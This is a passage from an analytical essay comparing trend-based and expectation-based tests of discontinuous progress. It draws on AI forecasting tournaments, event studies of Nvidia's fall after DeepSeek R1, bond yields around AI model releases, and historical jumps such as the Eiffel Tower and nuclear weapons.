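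The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament ran from June to October 2022, and part of it took place after the MATH result. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast on 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute checked the forecasts against them. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* summarises the institute's report. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to the AI outcomes that surprised them most. For a test score, such a probability only makes sense as the chance of a score at least that high. QuALITY tests how well a system understands long texts.

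| Outcome | Superforecasters | Surprise | AI domain experts | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 3.4 bits | 21.4% | 2.2 bits |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 3.8 bits | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 2.3 bits | 43.5% | 1.2 bits |
| Olympiad gold level, July 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 bits | 8.6% | 3.5 bits |

With the 10% threshold from the invented example, three of these four results are discontinuous relative to the superforecasters, but only the Olympiad is discontinuous relative to the experts. The Olympiad question was unusual because it concerned a single event, with no series of scores to extend. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also bet on it. People could have taken the MATH result as a hint, but a mathematician commenting on Steinhardt's 2022 post was surprised that the Metaculus date for an Olympiad gold had barely moved after that result. The 2025 systems all failed the sixth problem,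 which is usually the hardest. *Hurtling through 2026*, one forecaster's check of his own predictions, reports that several systems got full marks a year later.

The institute now surveys a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, on new questions each month. In late 2025 it asked the panel to predict the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

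A reader pointed out that this benchmark measures little, since the relevant set had only 15 problems and a score of 33% means solving five. When the panel was asked, the four leading models had solved one problem each and three different problems between them. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. A model with an independent 14% chance on each problem would solve five or more of the 15 about one time in twenty, so luck could account for part of the gap. The forecasters also disagreed far more than the median suggests, as a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030.

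### Errors in the other direction

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, as when the tournament's participants expected green technology to advance much faster than it did. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the domain experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasts were 32 and 60 times too high, a large surprise that someone who counts only unexpectedly high results will miss.

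A survey of forecasts for AI in 2025 gives mixed results. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of the year with the results. Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, and the last column shows how often these contained the result.

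| Metric | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
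| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

If these people judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of their intervals should contain the result over many questions. The average for the five benchmarks is 81%, but the OSWorld row may use an older figure, because Epoch AI raised that result from 66.3% after publication. Forecasters who expected fast progress were therefore not surprised by the 2025 benchmarks as a whole, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

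The AI 2027 scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. The authors later graded their predictions for that year. Replying to a comment on the grades, they said they had overestimated how much AI tools sped up research in early 2025. They had made that estimate before METR published a study that measured AI tools slowing people down. They thought that by late 2025 the speed-up had reached about the level they originally estimated for early 2025. That makes the error well under a year, though they stressed that the true figure is very uncertain. The scenario was also faster than their own median forecast, so slower progress may not have surprised them. A scenario is a poor baseline unless its writers say how likely they think it is.

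### Whether surprise measures AI or the forecasters

Superforecasters gave low probabilities to all four AI results in the tournament. If the four had been independent, the surprises would add up to 15 bits, or odds of about one in 32,000. But general improvements in language models drove all four, so one mistaken belief about those models could explain most of that figure. The objection is that such a mistake is a fact about the forecasters, not about AI progress. Someone who always expects half as much progress as happens will be surprised every year, even if progress follows a straight line, and the expectation-based test would count a discontinuity every year.

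Steinhardt considered a version of this in 2022 and still thought progress was surprising. The forecasters had done better than he had, and probably better than the typical researcher. The specialists at Samotsvety, whom he had chosen for their record, were also surprised. This is good evidence that the forecasters weren't lazy or unusually ignorant, but it doesn't show that anything abrupt happened, because a whole field can share a bias.

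One remedy is to recalibrate by replacing a group's stated probability with the frequency at which such results have actually occurred. Suppose results to which superforecasters give 2% or 3% happen 15% of the time. The Olympiad result then carries 2.7 bits of surprise and no longer falls below a 10% threshold. Recalibrating removes a bias that is the same every year, so only results that are unusual even for people with that bias remain surprising.

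Individual forecasters have managed something like this. After the 2022 results, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had also seen the 2022 results, and Steinhardt had publicly called their MMLU median too low, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. In August 2023 he used the updated Metaculus forecast to check the tournament's predictions for 2024. If a group is calibrated, results should exceed its 95th percentile 5% of the time. For MATH, the Metaculus forecast implied a 25% chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, a 15% chance for the AI experts' and a 7% chance for Steinhardt's.

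Recalibration needs a long record, though, and four related questions are far too few to estimate a correction. The bias also changes once people know about it. One tournament participant cited Steinhardt's results as a warning not to underestimate progress again. In the 2025 survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was too low before o3 came out and somewhat too high afterwards, so a correction based on the earlier forecasts would have made the later ones worse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running score for each forecaster. Over time, these tournaments would provide enough data for recalibration.

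The alternative is to compare the forecasters with a naive extrapolation, which can be hard to beat. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations. In the tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat either a rule that nothing changes or a rule that the current trend continues. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. These results cover all 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, so they don't show that extrapolation would have done better on the AI questions.

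On particular questions, the comparison can separate a forecaster's mistake from a change in AI. Epoch AI read the explanations that some respondents to the 2025 survey gave and found that they underestimated Cybench results partly because they did not extrapolate the benchmark's own trend. For revenue, many respondents did extrapolate, at two or three times a year, but from an outdated starting figure that the survey had given them. Tripling the corrected figure of $6.4 billion still gives only $19.2 billion, far below the actual $30.4 billion. The revenue result is therefore more plausibly a jump, because it also surprised the people who extended the trend.

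The comparison depends on which naive rule is used. For MATH in 2022, assuming no change gives 6.9%, which is further from the actual 50.3% than the forecasters' 12.7%, so the result looks like a real jump. But one of Steinhardt's readers suggested looking at how far scores on other benchmarks had moved soon after their release. On LAMBADA, a test of language understanding, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who started from cases like that would have put much more than a tiny probability on 50%, though the reader admitted to thinking of this only after seeing the result.

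## Stock and bond prices as a record of what was expected

Past share prices are useful evidence of what people expected because they were set before the result was known, whereas a baseline chosen afterwards proves little. A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what buyers expect those profits to be. That price already reflects any news buyers expected and should move only on the part they didn't.

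Suppose a chipmaker's share would be worth $100 if no cheap rival to American AI models appeared and $80 if one did. Buyers who put the chance of a rival at 25% will pay about $95. When the rival appears, the price falls by $15. If they had put the chance at 90%, they would have paid only $82, and the same news would lower the price by $2. In general,

price change = (1 − p) × effect

where p is the probability that buyers gave to the event, and the effect is the difference between the share's value with the event and without it. A fall of $15 could therefore mean a probability of 25% and an effect of $20, or a probability of 70% and an effect of $50. To work out how surprised investors were, one has to know the effect from somewhere else.

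### How an event study works

Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the event, so economists use an event study to remove the ordinary movement. The researcher first chooses the date when the news reached investors and a window of trading days around it. A short window keeps out unrelated news, while a long one catches leaks and slow reactions.

The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves with the market, using trading days before the window. This gives two numbers. Alpha (α) is the share's average daily return when the market is flat, and beta (β) is how many per cent the share tends to move when the market moves by 1%. The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the normal movement:

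abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

If the window covers several days, the researcher adds up the daily abnormal returns. Finally, the researcher compares the total with the share's ordinary variation, since a volatile share can move several per cent on a day without news.

Take Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, on Monday 27 January 2025. Hansen and Alpert (2025), in *AI Stock Rout*, report that its shares fell 17% while an index of the whole US market fell 1.45%. Assume that alpha is zero, beta is 2 and the standard deviation of daily abnormal returns is 2.5 percentage points. These are round numbers for the example, not estimates. Then

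abnormal return = −17 − (0 + 2 × −1.45) = −14.1%

which is 5.6 standard deviations. The choice of beta matters little here, since a beta of 1 gives about −15.6% and a beta of 3 about −12.7%. Nvidia is also part of the index, so some of the market's fall was its own, and the method slightly understates the abnormal return.

### Nvidia and DeepSeek

Nvidia lost roughly $590 billion in market value in one day as investors reacted to R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, calls this the largest one-day loss for any company in US history. The record partly reflects how big Nvidia had become. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites the loss when it classes R1's release as a "punctuation event", a sudden break in the development of AI, and describes the market's reaction as immediate.

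Prices fell a week after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January. According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, they moved only after figures on the app's popularity and outside analyses had circulated. By 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US rankings (*Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky*, 2026). An event study with a window of a day or two around the release would have missed the fall. Prices show when investors changed their minds, which may be well after the information became public.

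Taboga attributes investors' alarm to the low cost of DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model, V3, at $5.576 million, excluding earlier research. The Stanford AI Index estimated $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. If a company could train a model near the frontier for so little, developers might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Most of the figures about DeepSeek came from the company itself, and later analyses questioned them.

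Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued within days that V3's training cost was nothing unusual. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* starts from his guess that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was nearly a year old, so an equally good model should by then have cost about a quarter as much to train. Amodei judged V3 to be worse than the American models, by a gap worth about a factor of two in training cost, so a model eight times cheaper than Sonnet would be "on trend". Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's", so he concluded that V3 was on trend at best.

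His argument is a trend-based test, and it can be put in years:

years ahead of trend = ln(cost on the trend ÷ actual cost) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

If Sonnet cost $30 million, the trend cost is $3.75 million and V3 was about three months behind. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was a month ahead. The result is more sensitive to the yearly factor. Amodei also mentions a 2020 estimate of 1.68 a year, which he considers out of date and which leaves out better hardware. With that factor and a $30 million Sonnet, V3 was about 11 months ahead. The choice of model to compare with V3 matters even more. V3 cost about a thirtieth of the estimate for Llama 3.1. If the two models were equally good, V3 was ahead by roughly two and a half years at Amodei's rate, less the months between the two models.

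Amodei compared the cost of a model with past costs, while the fall in Nvidia's shares reflected a change in the profits that investors expected Nvidia to make. A model can be exactly on the cost curve and still surprise people who had not been following it. Amodei also calls the fall in the share price "baffling". He argues that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models, so they buy at least as many chips. In the formula above, he thinks the effect on Nvidia was not negative, however surprised investors were. He does grant that a Chinese company had never before been the first to demonstrate an expected fall in cost.

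Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. His company competes with it, and his essay defends US limits on selling advanced chips to China, which would look less useful if good models needed few chips. Only Anthropic can check the cost of Sonnet, and the fourfold rate is his own guess. But he accepts DeepSeek's reported cost, even though a higher true cost would help his conclusion by putting V3 further behind the trend. Part of his evidence is also public. Sonnet sold for about a tenth of the original GPT-4's price 15 months after it, while scoring higher on almost every benchmark. That means the price fell about sixfold a year.

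Confino (2025) reported the next day, in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, that some on Wall Street also thought investors had overreacted. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. This fits Amodei's prediction about chip demand, but it doesn't prove that the investors' fear was unreasonable on 27 January, since a sensible forecast can turn out wrong.

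### The same news and different shares

Taboga compares the DeepSeek episode with the release of Kimi K3 by Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, in July 2026. Both models were close to the frontier when they came out. DeepSeek's R1 was very cheap to use, but K3 cost about as much as other leading models. The table gives the percentage change in price over the two windows. The first window covers a single day's trading.

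| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| MiniMax | no figure | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | no figure | −35.1% |

With the same assumed beta of 2 against the S&P 500, Nvidia's abnormal return around K3 is −1.6%, well within its ordinary variation. The big losses were at MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese developers that sell models much like K3 and have no larger business to support them. Someone who looked only at Nvidia would conclude that R1 was a shock and K3 was not, but Zhipu's losses point to the opposite conclusion about K3. Neither share price measures how capable the models were.

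Good news about AI can therefore lower an AI company's share price and raise other prices on the same day. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) finds that US firms with high exposure to generative AI earned an abnormal return 1.2% higher around DeepSeek's release than firms with low exposure. The high-exposure firms use AI models, so a cheaper model cuts their costs.

Companies were also reporting earnings during both windows, and the July window overlapped with a wider fall in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these causes, and warns that the falls in the table are not even an upper limit on the effect of the releases. Subtracting the market's movement doesn't solve this, because semiconductor news affects Nvidia more than it affects the market.

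### What bond yields might show

A company's profits depend on its rivals as well as on AI, so some economists look at government bonds instead. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that even the direction of the effect on shares is unclear. Rapid growth would raise profits, but it could also raise the interest rate at which investors discount them, and a risk of extinction would lower share prices. They argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, give a clearer signal. In a simple version of the theory,

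real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + d

Here ρ is how impatient people are, g is the yearly growth they expect in their consumption, and d is the yearly probability of extinction. γ is how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. People have less reason to save if they expect to become rich soon or to die soon, so lenders need a higher interest rate in both cases.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts covering 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth went with higher real interest rates. In the online post that first set out the argument, they noted that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did) was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong.

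Low interest rates are much better evidence against near-certainty of transformative AI than against a one-in-five chance of it. Suppose a buyer of a 30-year bond thinks there is a 50% chance that the final payment will be worthless to her, because everyone will be either dead or immensely rich. She will pay half as much for the bond, which raises its annual yield by about 2.3 percentage points. At a probability of 20%, the yield rises by only about 0.7 points, and government borrowing or central-bank policy could hide an increase that small.

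The theory itself is also in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. In some models, growth comes largely from new kinds of goods, which keep extra money valuable, so real rates can stay flat or fall. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households competing for wealth because wealth will decide how much AI labour each controls. In this model, one-year rates are 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. In a model Maresca published a year later, AI can lower the rate on safe bonds.

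*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) uses a method close to an event study to measure how bond yields changed around major AI model releases. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025, with windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi compared these changes with those around random dates in the same years, drawn 5,000 times. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, they estimated that random dates would produce changes this large about 4% of the time for the shorter window and 13% for the longer one.

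The researchers then sorted the releases by how Metaculus forecasts changed in the surrounding weeks. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the first group. In the shorter window, but not the longer one, larger changes in the forecast also came with larger changes in yields. Yields did not rise around the second group. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not really bad news, since another Metaculus forecast, the probability of human-level AI before 2040, rose slightly around them too.

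Yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory predicts that good news about AI should raise them. Taken literally, a simple model based on that theory implies that the average release lowered expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because Andrews and Farboodi set γ at 2. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that the first version of Andrews and Farboodi's results implied that the releases of 2023 and 2024 alone lowered yields by a total of 1.5 percentage points, when yields averaged around 4.25%. If investors learn from each release, they shouldn't keep being surprised in the same direction. The 2021 forecasters of MATH and MMLU scores had a similar bias, but it is harder to believe that a bias would persist through 30 releases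 in a market where anyone could profit by correcting it.

Other explanations do not require pessimism about growth. AI might shift wealth to people who own shares, so that the people who buy bonds expect to consume less, or it might enrich people who save most of what they gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) also question the pessimistic reading in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, and propose that faster growth would make US government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the cost of insuring against a US default and found no strong pattern.

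Björkegren's follow-up raises a more basic difficulty, which is that the conclusion depends on which releases count as events, much as a trend-based result depends on the choice of curve. He studied 47 models, 23 of them open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. In windows of 15 trading days on each side of a release, yields fell by about 0.1 points for the closed models and rose by about 0.1 points for the open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. He also did not find the pattern that Andrews and Farboodi emphasise, in which the reaction depends on whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date. Andrews and Farboodi's result still holds when they add Meta and DeepSeek to their list, but Björkegren's list also includes Alibaba, Mistral and the open models from Google and OpenAI.

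Another problem is that yields started falling 10 to 15 trading days before the releases. Leaks may explain this, since some outsiders try models early, but METR got GPT-4.5 a week before the public, which covers only part of the gap. The windows also overlap, since thirty windows of 61 trading days total 1,830 days in a period with only about 800. The average day therefore falls into more than two windows, and the regression handles this by assuming that the effects of different releases add up. Other news is also hard to exclude. For example, GPT-4 came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. The results hold when any single release date is dropped, but lose statistical significance when some combinations of two or three are dropped.

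### When a price is the better baseline

Prices have a clear advantage over a forecasting panel because nobody has to think of the question in advance. Andrews and Farboodi also expect financial markets to update faster than Metaculus, because Metaculus users don't bet money. For an unforeseen event that plainly changes one company's profits, such as a new rival to Zhipu, an event study is therefore probably the best available record of surprise.

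But a price from the day before the event reflects only what investors expected one day ahead. If investors in the invented example had known about the data centre in December 2025, as the industry panel did, they would have bought the developer's shares then, and the price would hardly have moved when the count reached 290 two years later. To find out whether a result would have surprised people two years earlier, a researcher has to ask a panel or add up two years of price changes, which include the effects of everything else that moved the price.

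A panel is also better for questions about capability. Its members can forecast a score on a particular test, whereas a share price depends on costs, competition and regulation as well. Some of the most relevant companies have had no listed shares. For Anthropic and OpenAI, Taboga had to use futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where low trading volumes may make the prices less informative.

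Prediction markets avoid part of this trade-off. Their contracts pay a fixed sum, say $1, if a stated event happens. The effect in the formula is known to be $1, so the price is roughly the probability that traders give to the event, and a jump in the price measures their surprise directly. Björkegren looks for leaks using a market on which week OpenAI would release GPT-5, where the price began to rise on 3 August 2025, four days before the release. As with a panel, though, someone has to write the question before the event.

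## Why the same event can pass one test and fail the other

A forecaster's median, a market price and an extended trend line are all baselines for judging the same result. The trend-based test and the expectation-based test disagree when their baselines lie far apart, and one line of algebra gives the size of the disagreement. Let y be the result, T the value of the trend on that date and F the median forecast. Adding and subtracting T gives

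y − F = (y − T) + (T − F)

The left side is how far the result exceeded the forecast. On the right, y − T is the deviation from trend, and T − F is the gap between the trend and the forecast. T and F are both predictions, so anyone can calculate the gap between them before the event.

The gap is positive when forecasters expect less than the trend. In the invented example, the industry panel did this for 2026. The trend stood at 160 solved problems, the panel's median was 152, and the result was 160:

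8 = 0 + 8

The whole error comes from the panel's doubts about the trend. For 2027 the trend stood at 170, but the panel knew about the data centre and its median was 280. The result was 290:

10 = 120 + (−110)

This time the gap is negative, and it cancels most of a very large deviation.

The identity measures the error in solved problems, whereas the expectation-based test needs a probability. The panel was wrong by 8 in 2026 and by 10 in 2027, yet it had given the first result a 5% chance and the second a 45% chance, because it was much less sure about 2027. If its forecasts were bell-shaped, their standard deviations were about 5 problems for 2026 and 80 for 2027. So an error only counts as a surprise if it is large compared with the spread of the forecast:

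strength of the surprise = (y − F) ÷ standard deviation of the forecast

This comes to about 1.6 for 2026 and 0.1 for 2027.

Two other forms of the identity are useful for historical cases. For a metric that grows exponentially, ratios on a logarithmic scale replace the differences. For a record that never falls, the identity also works in dates:

years early = years ahead of trend + (median forecast date − date when the trend would have arrived)

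### A jump that people had planned in public

The Eiffel Tower was 300 metres tall, 131 metres taller than the previous record. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts it 9,449 years ahead of the trend in the tallest structures ever built. The trend is a straight line from a 5-metre structure in 10,000 BC to the Washington Monument, which reached 169.3 metres in 1884. The line rises by 1.4 centimetres a year and would have reached 300 metres around the year 11338.

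People in Paris knew much earlier. In 1884 the French government announced an international exposition for 1889, and the engineer Gustave Eiffel soon proposed a 300-metre iron tower for it, according to the architecture site ArchDaily. *The Eiffel Tower*, a page on the French government site Chemins de mémoire, dates his licence for metal structures over 300 metres tall to 18 September 1884. The organisers announced a competition for the exposition in the Official Gazette, according to Google Arts & Culture, and asked entrants to study the possibility of a 300-metre tower on the Champ-de-Mars. Work began in January 1887 and finished on 31 March 1889.

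A Parisian who looked at the building site in 1888 and forecast 300 metres for 1889 was therefore right on time. In dates, the identity gives

0 = 9,449 + (1889 − 11338)

The gap cancels a jump of more than nine thousand years. A plan is not a forecast, and people had proposed similar towers since at least the 1830s without building one. But a half-finished tower is stronger evidence of what people expected than we have for most technologies of the period.

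### Inside knowledge of the technology

The first telegraph cable under the Atlantic was 2,085 years ahead of trend in 1858, but it worked badly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* reports that the cable lasted only six weeks and that a message from the Queen took more than sixteen hours to send. A permanent cable followed in 1866, 1,335 years ahead of a trend that already included the first cable.

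Korzekwa uses the second cable to show that extrapolating from past values can miss relevant details. The cable performed about as well as a typical high-performance telegraph cable of its day, so its speed would have seemed ordinary to anyone who knew about cables. He suggests that such a person would have asked how long it would take to get a normal cable working, or when someone would pay for the next expedition. Reasoning from the details of a case in this way is called taking the inside view. Taking the outside view means predicting from what usually happens in similar cases, which here means extending the curve.

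Suppose an engineer in 1865 gave a 40% chance that a cable would be working by the end of 1866. Her median forecast is then that the old record will stand, so by the identity her error is about as large as the deviation from trend. Yet she gave a 40% chance to almost exactly what happened, far above the 10% threshold. When a forecast is split between two very different outcomes, its median is a poor summary, and only the probabilities show whether the result was a surprise. The engineer could predict the cable's speed quite well, but she didn't know whether or when it would work.

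### A trend that became clear only afterwards

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber nonstop from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots. Until then passenger liners had held the transatlantic speed record, which rose from 11 knots in 1841 to 26 in 1909. AI Impacts puts the flight 351 years ahead of a straight line through the liners' records. An exponential through the same two speeds, growing by about 1.3% a year, puts it only about 101 years ahead.

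Korzekwa compares crossing times and finds that the flight came about 500 years early on the linear trend. He points out that nobody in 1919 could tell whether steamships were improving linearly or exponentially, and that ships' later records showed the trend was linear. The 500-year figure therefore suits someone who wants to know what happened, but someone who wants to know how wrong a forecast would have been at the time might use the exponential trend and get a much smaller number.

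An event can pass one test and fail the other because Korzekwa's two questions, how technology progressed and how well we would have predicted it, can have different answers. We can describe progress using data from after the event, but a simulated prediction can use only what people had at the time.

His distinction also splits the gap in the identity. Let S be what a sensible forecaster could have predicted from the information available at the time. Then

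T − F = (T − S) + (S − F)

The first part comes from hindsight and from information that the curve leaves out, such as the plans for a tower. The second is the forecasters' own mistake. Steinhardt raised the second part when he asked whether his forecasters had just been bad at predicting MATH scores. Researchers can reduce the first part by fitting the trend only to data from before the event, as Anthropic did when it refitted its index to assess Claude Mythos Preview.

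Knowing in hindsight which curve to use matters much less for predicting a speed than for predicting a date. At the time of the flight, the straight line put the fastest liner at about 28 knots and the exponential at about 29, so a forecaster using either would have been wrong by roughly 77 knots. The curves move further apart over time, so they differ greatly on how long ships would have taken to reach 106 knots. The straight line gives 351 years and the exponential gives 101.

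A newspaper reader in the spring of 1919 could have expected a non-stop flight across the Atlantic without looking at either curve. Four teams were competing to make the first one, and in May a seaplane had already crossed with stops on the way.

### Secret and scattered knowledge

Nuclear weapons pass the trend-based test more easily than almost anything else. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that in 1940 nobody had ever made an explosive twice as effective as TNT by weight, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equaled about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, assuming exponential growth since early gunpowder. The jump is still more than three thousand years if the trend is a straight line, or an exponential that leaves out early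 gunpowder.

Whether the bomb was a surprise depends on whom one asks. Physicists mostly came to believe that nuclear weapons were plausible from about 1939, writes Grace (2015), in *What’s up with nuclear weapons?*, and the United States spent heavily on them within a few years. Suppose that a physicist on the Manhattan Project, the secret American bomb programme, expected the first bomb to be 2,000 times as effective as TNT. The best chemical explosive was about 1.85 times as effective, so her forecast was ten doublings above the trend. Counted in doublings, the identity gives

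1.17 = 11.25 + (−10.08)

She underestimated the bomb by a little over one doubling. A member of the public who knew nothing of the project and extended the old trend would have underestimated it by all 11.25 doublings.

Someone who knew the physics could have expected nuclear weapons to bring such a large jump in explosive power. Grace explains that nuclear reactions involve roughly a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones. A bomb also needs a critical mass of material before the chain reaction starts, so she argues that the first weapons could not have been weak. A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible, for example if low-grade plutonium makes the bomb blow itself apart early. Another replied that the relevant measure is explosive power per kilogram, and that even a very small nuclear weapon is closer to other nuclear weapons on that measure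 than to chemical ones. In any case, physicists could predict the size of the jump better than they could predict whether a bomb would work in time for the war.

Insiders also had incomplete information. Korzekwa thinks it plausible that nobody knew the state of both the American and the German programmes when the first bomb exploded. Information that wasn't secret could also be scattered. Records for bridge spans, building heights and altitude came from different parts of the world, and probably nobody at the time had the full list that a researcher can now compile. Contemporaries may therefore have been unable to draw the modern trend line, even with the best method. This is another source of the gap between T and S, and it can make a jump look larger or smaller than it would have looked at the time.

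### Five years before and one month before

The forecasters in these cases knew different things, but how far ahead they were forecasting also matters, as it did for the invented count of 290. The Eiffel Tower is an example of how quickly a surprise can disappear.

| Date of forecast | Time until completion | What people could know |
|---|---|---|
| March 1884 | Five years | People had proposed similar towers for decades, but nobody had built one |
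| October 1884 | Four and a half years | Eiffel had a licence for metal structures over 300 metres |
| February 1887 | About two years | Work had started |
| February 1889 | One month | The tower was nearly finished |

In March 1884, a forecaster would have had little reason to predict that the tallest structure in March 1889 would be 300 metres high. By February 1889, any other forecast would have been odd. The Eiffel Tower's deviation from trend is 9,449 years at both dates, because no new record was set between the Washington Monument and the tower. The MATH forecasts followed the same pattern.

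The trend-based test also has a forecast horizon, although its users rarely mention it. AI Impacts always extends the trend from the last record before the jump, which amounts to forecasting on the date of that record. The horizon is two years for the George Washington Bridge and about three for nuclear weapons, five for the Eiffel Tower, eight for the second cable and ten for the transatlantic flight. Comparing these jumps with forecasts made a month beforehand would change both the horizon and the kind of baseline, and the shorter horizon would make the forecasts look better. A fairer comparison would use forecasts made at about the time of the last record.

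Some results surprise people however late they make their forecasts. Forecasts improve as an event approaches only if forecasters can see new evidence about it. Anyone can watch a tower being built, but only insiders can see the progress of a secret project. Forecasts made a month before the first nuclear test would therefore have left the public about as surprised as forecasts made five years before.

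### What AI Impacts recorded about anticipation

Measuring how often the tests disagree requires knowing whether people expected each jump. AI Impacts planned to collect this information. Its summary spreadsheet has columns for evidence that people anticipated the jump, clear reasons why they might have anticipated it, a guess at how many years in advance major governments did, and whether AI Impacts or the person who suggested the case had.

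The first three columns appear to be empty for all 88 jumps. Some jumps have a single entry, either a 1, a 0 or a question mark. These entries probably belong to the fourth column, since the 1s go to well-known candidates such as the printing press, Eli Whitney's cotton gin and nuclear weapons. But the fourth column is about researchers looking back, so an entry there doesn't show what anyone believed at the time. The Eiffel Tower, perhaps the clearest case of a jump that people saw coming, has no entry in any of the four.

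One of AI Impacts' reasons for studying jumps is that advanced AI is arguably more likely to be surprising if it arrives in a large discontinuity. With the columns filled in, one could check whether past jumps that were further ahead of trend also surprised more people. Korzekwa lists a similar question that the simulation approach would answer, which is how often we would have seen hints that a jump was about to happen. The cases here give a mixed answer, but they can't be used to estimate a frequency because they were chosen to illustrate how the two tests diverge.

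Finding out what people expected is manageable, because the 88 jumps come from 63 separate events and one could start with the ten that produced the large robust jumps. Newspapers, patents, contracts and government budgets could show those expectations in many of the ten cases, though probably not for the Pyramid of Djoser.

### Where the two views part

Someone could accept the identity and all of these cases and still disagree about which baseline should decide whether a jump is a discontinuity.

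Part of the disagreement is about whether any trend can be defined without an observer's choices. The size of several jumps depends heavily on how one interprets past progress.

| Event | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 9,449 years (tallest structure ever built) | 54 years (tallest freestanding structure still standing) |
| Second Atlantic cable | 1,335 years (straight line) | About 12 years (exponential) |
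| First non-stop Atlantic flight | 351 years (straight line) | About 101 years (exponential) |
| Nuclear weapons, energy per kilogram | About 7,000 years (exponential since early gunpowder) | More than 3,000 years (other curves) |
| Nuclear weapons, energy per dollar | No clear jump | No clear jump |

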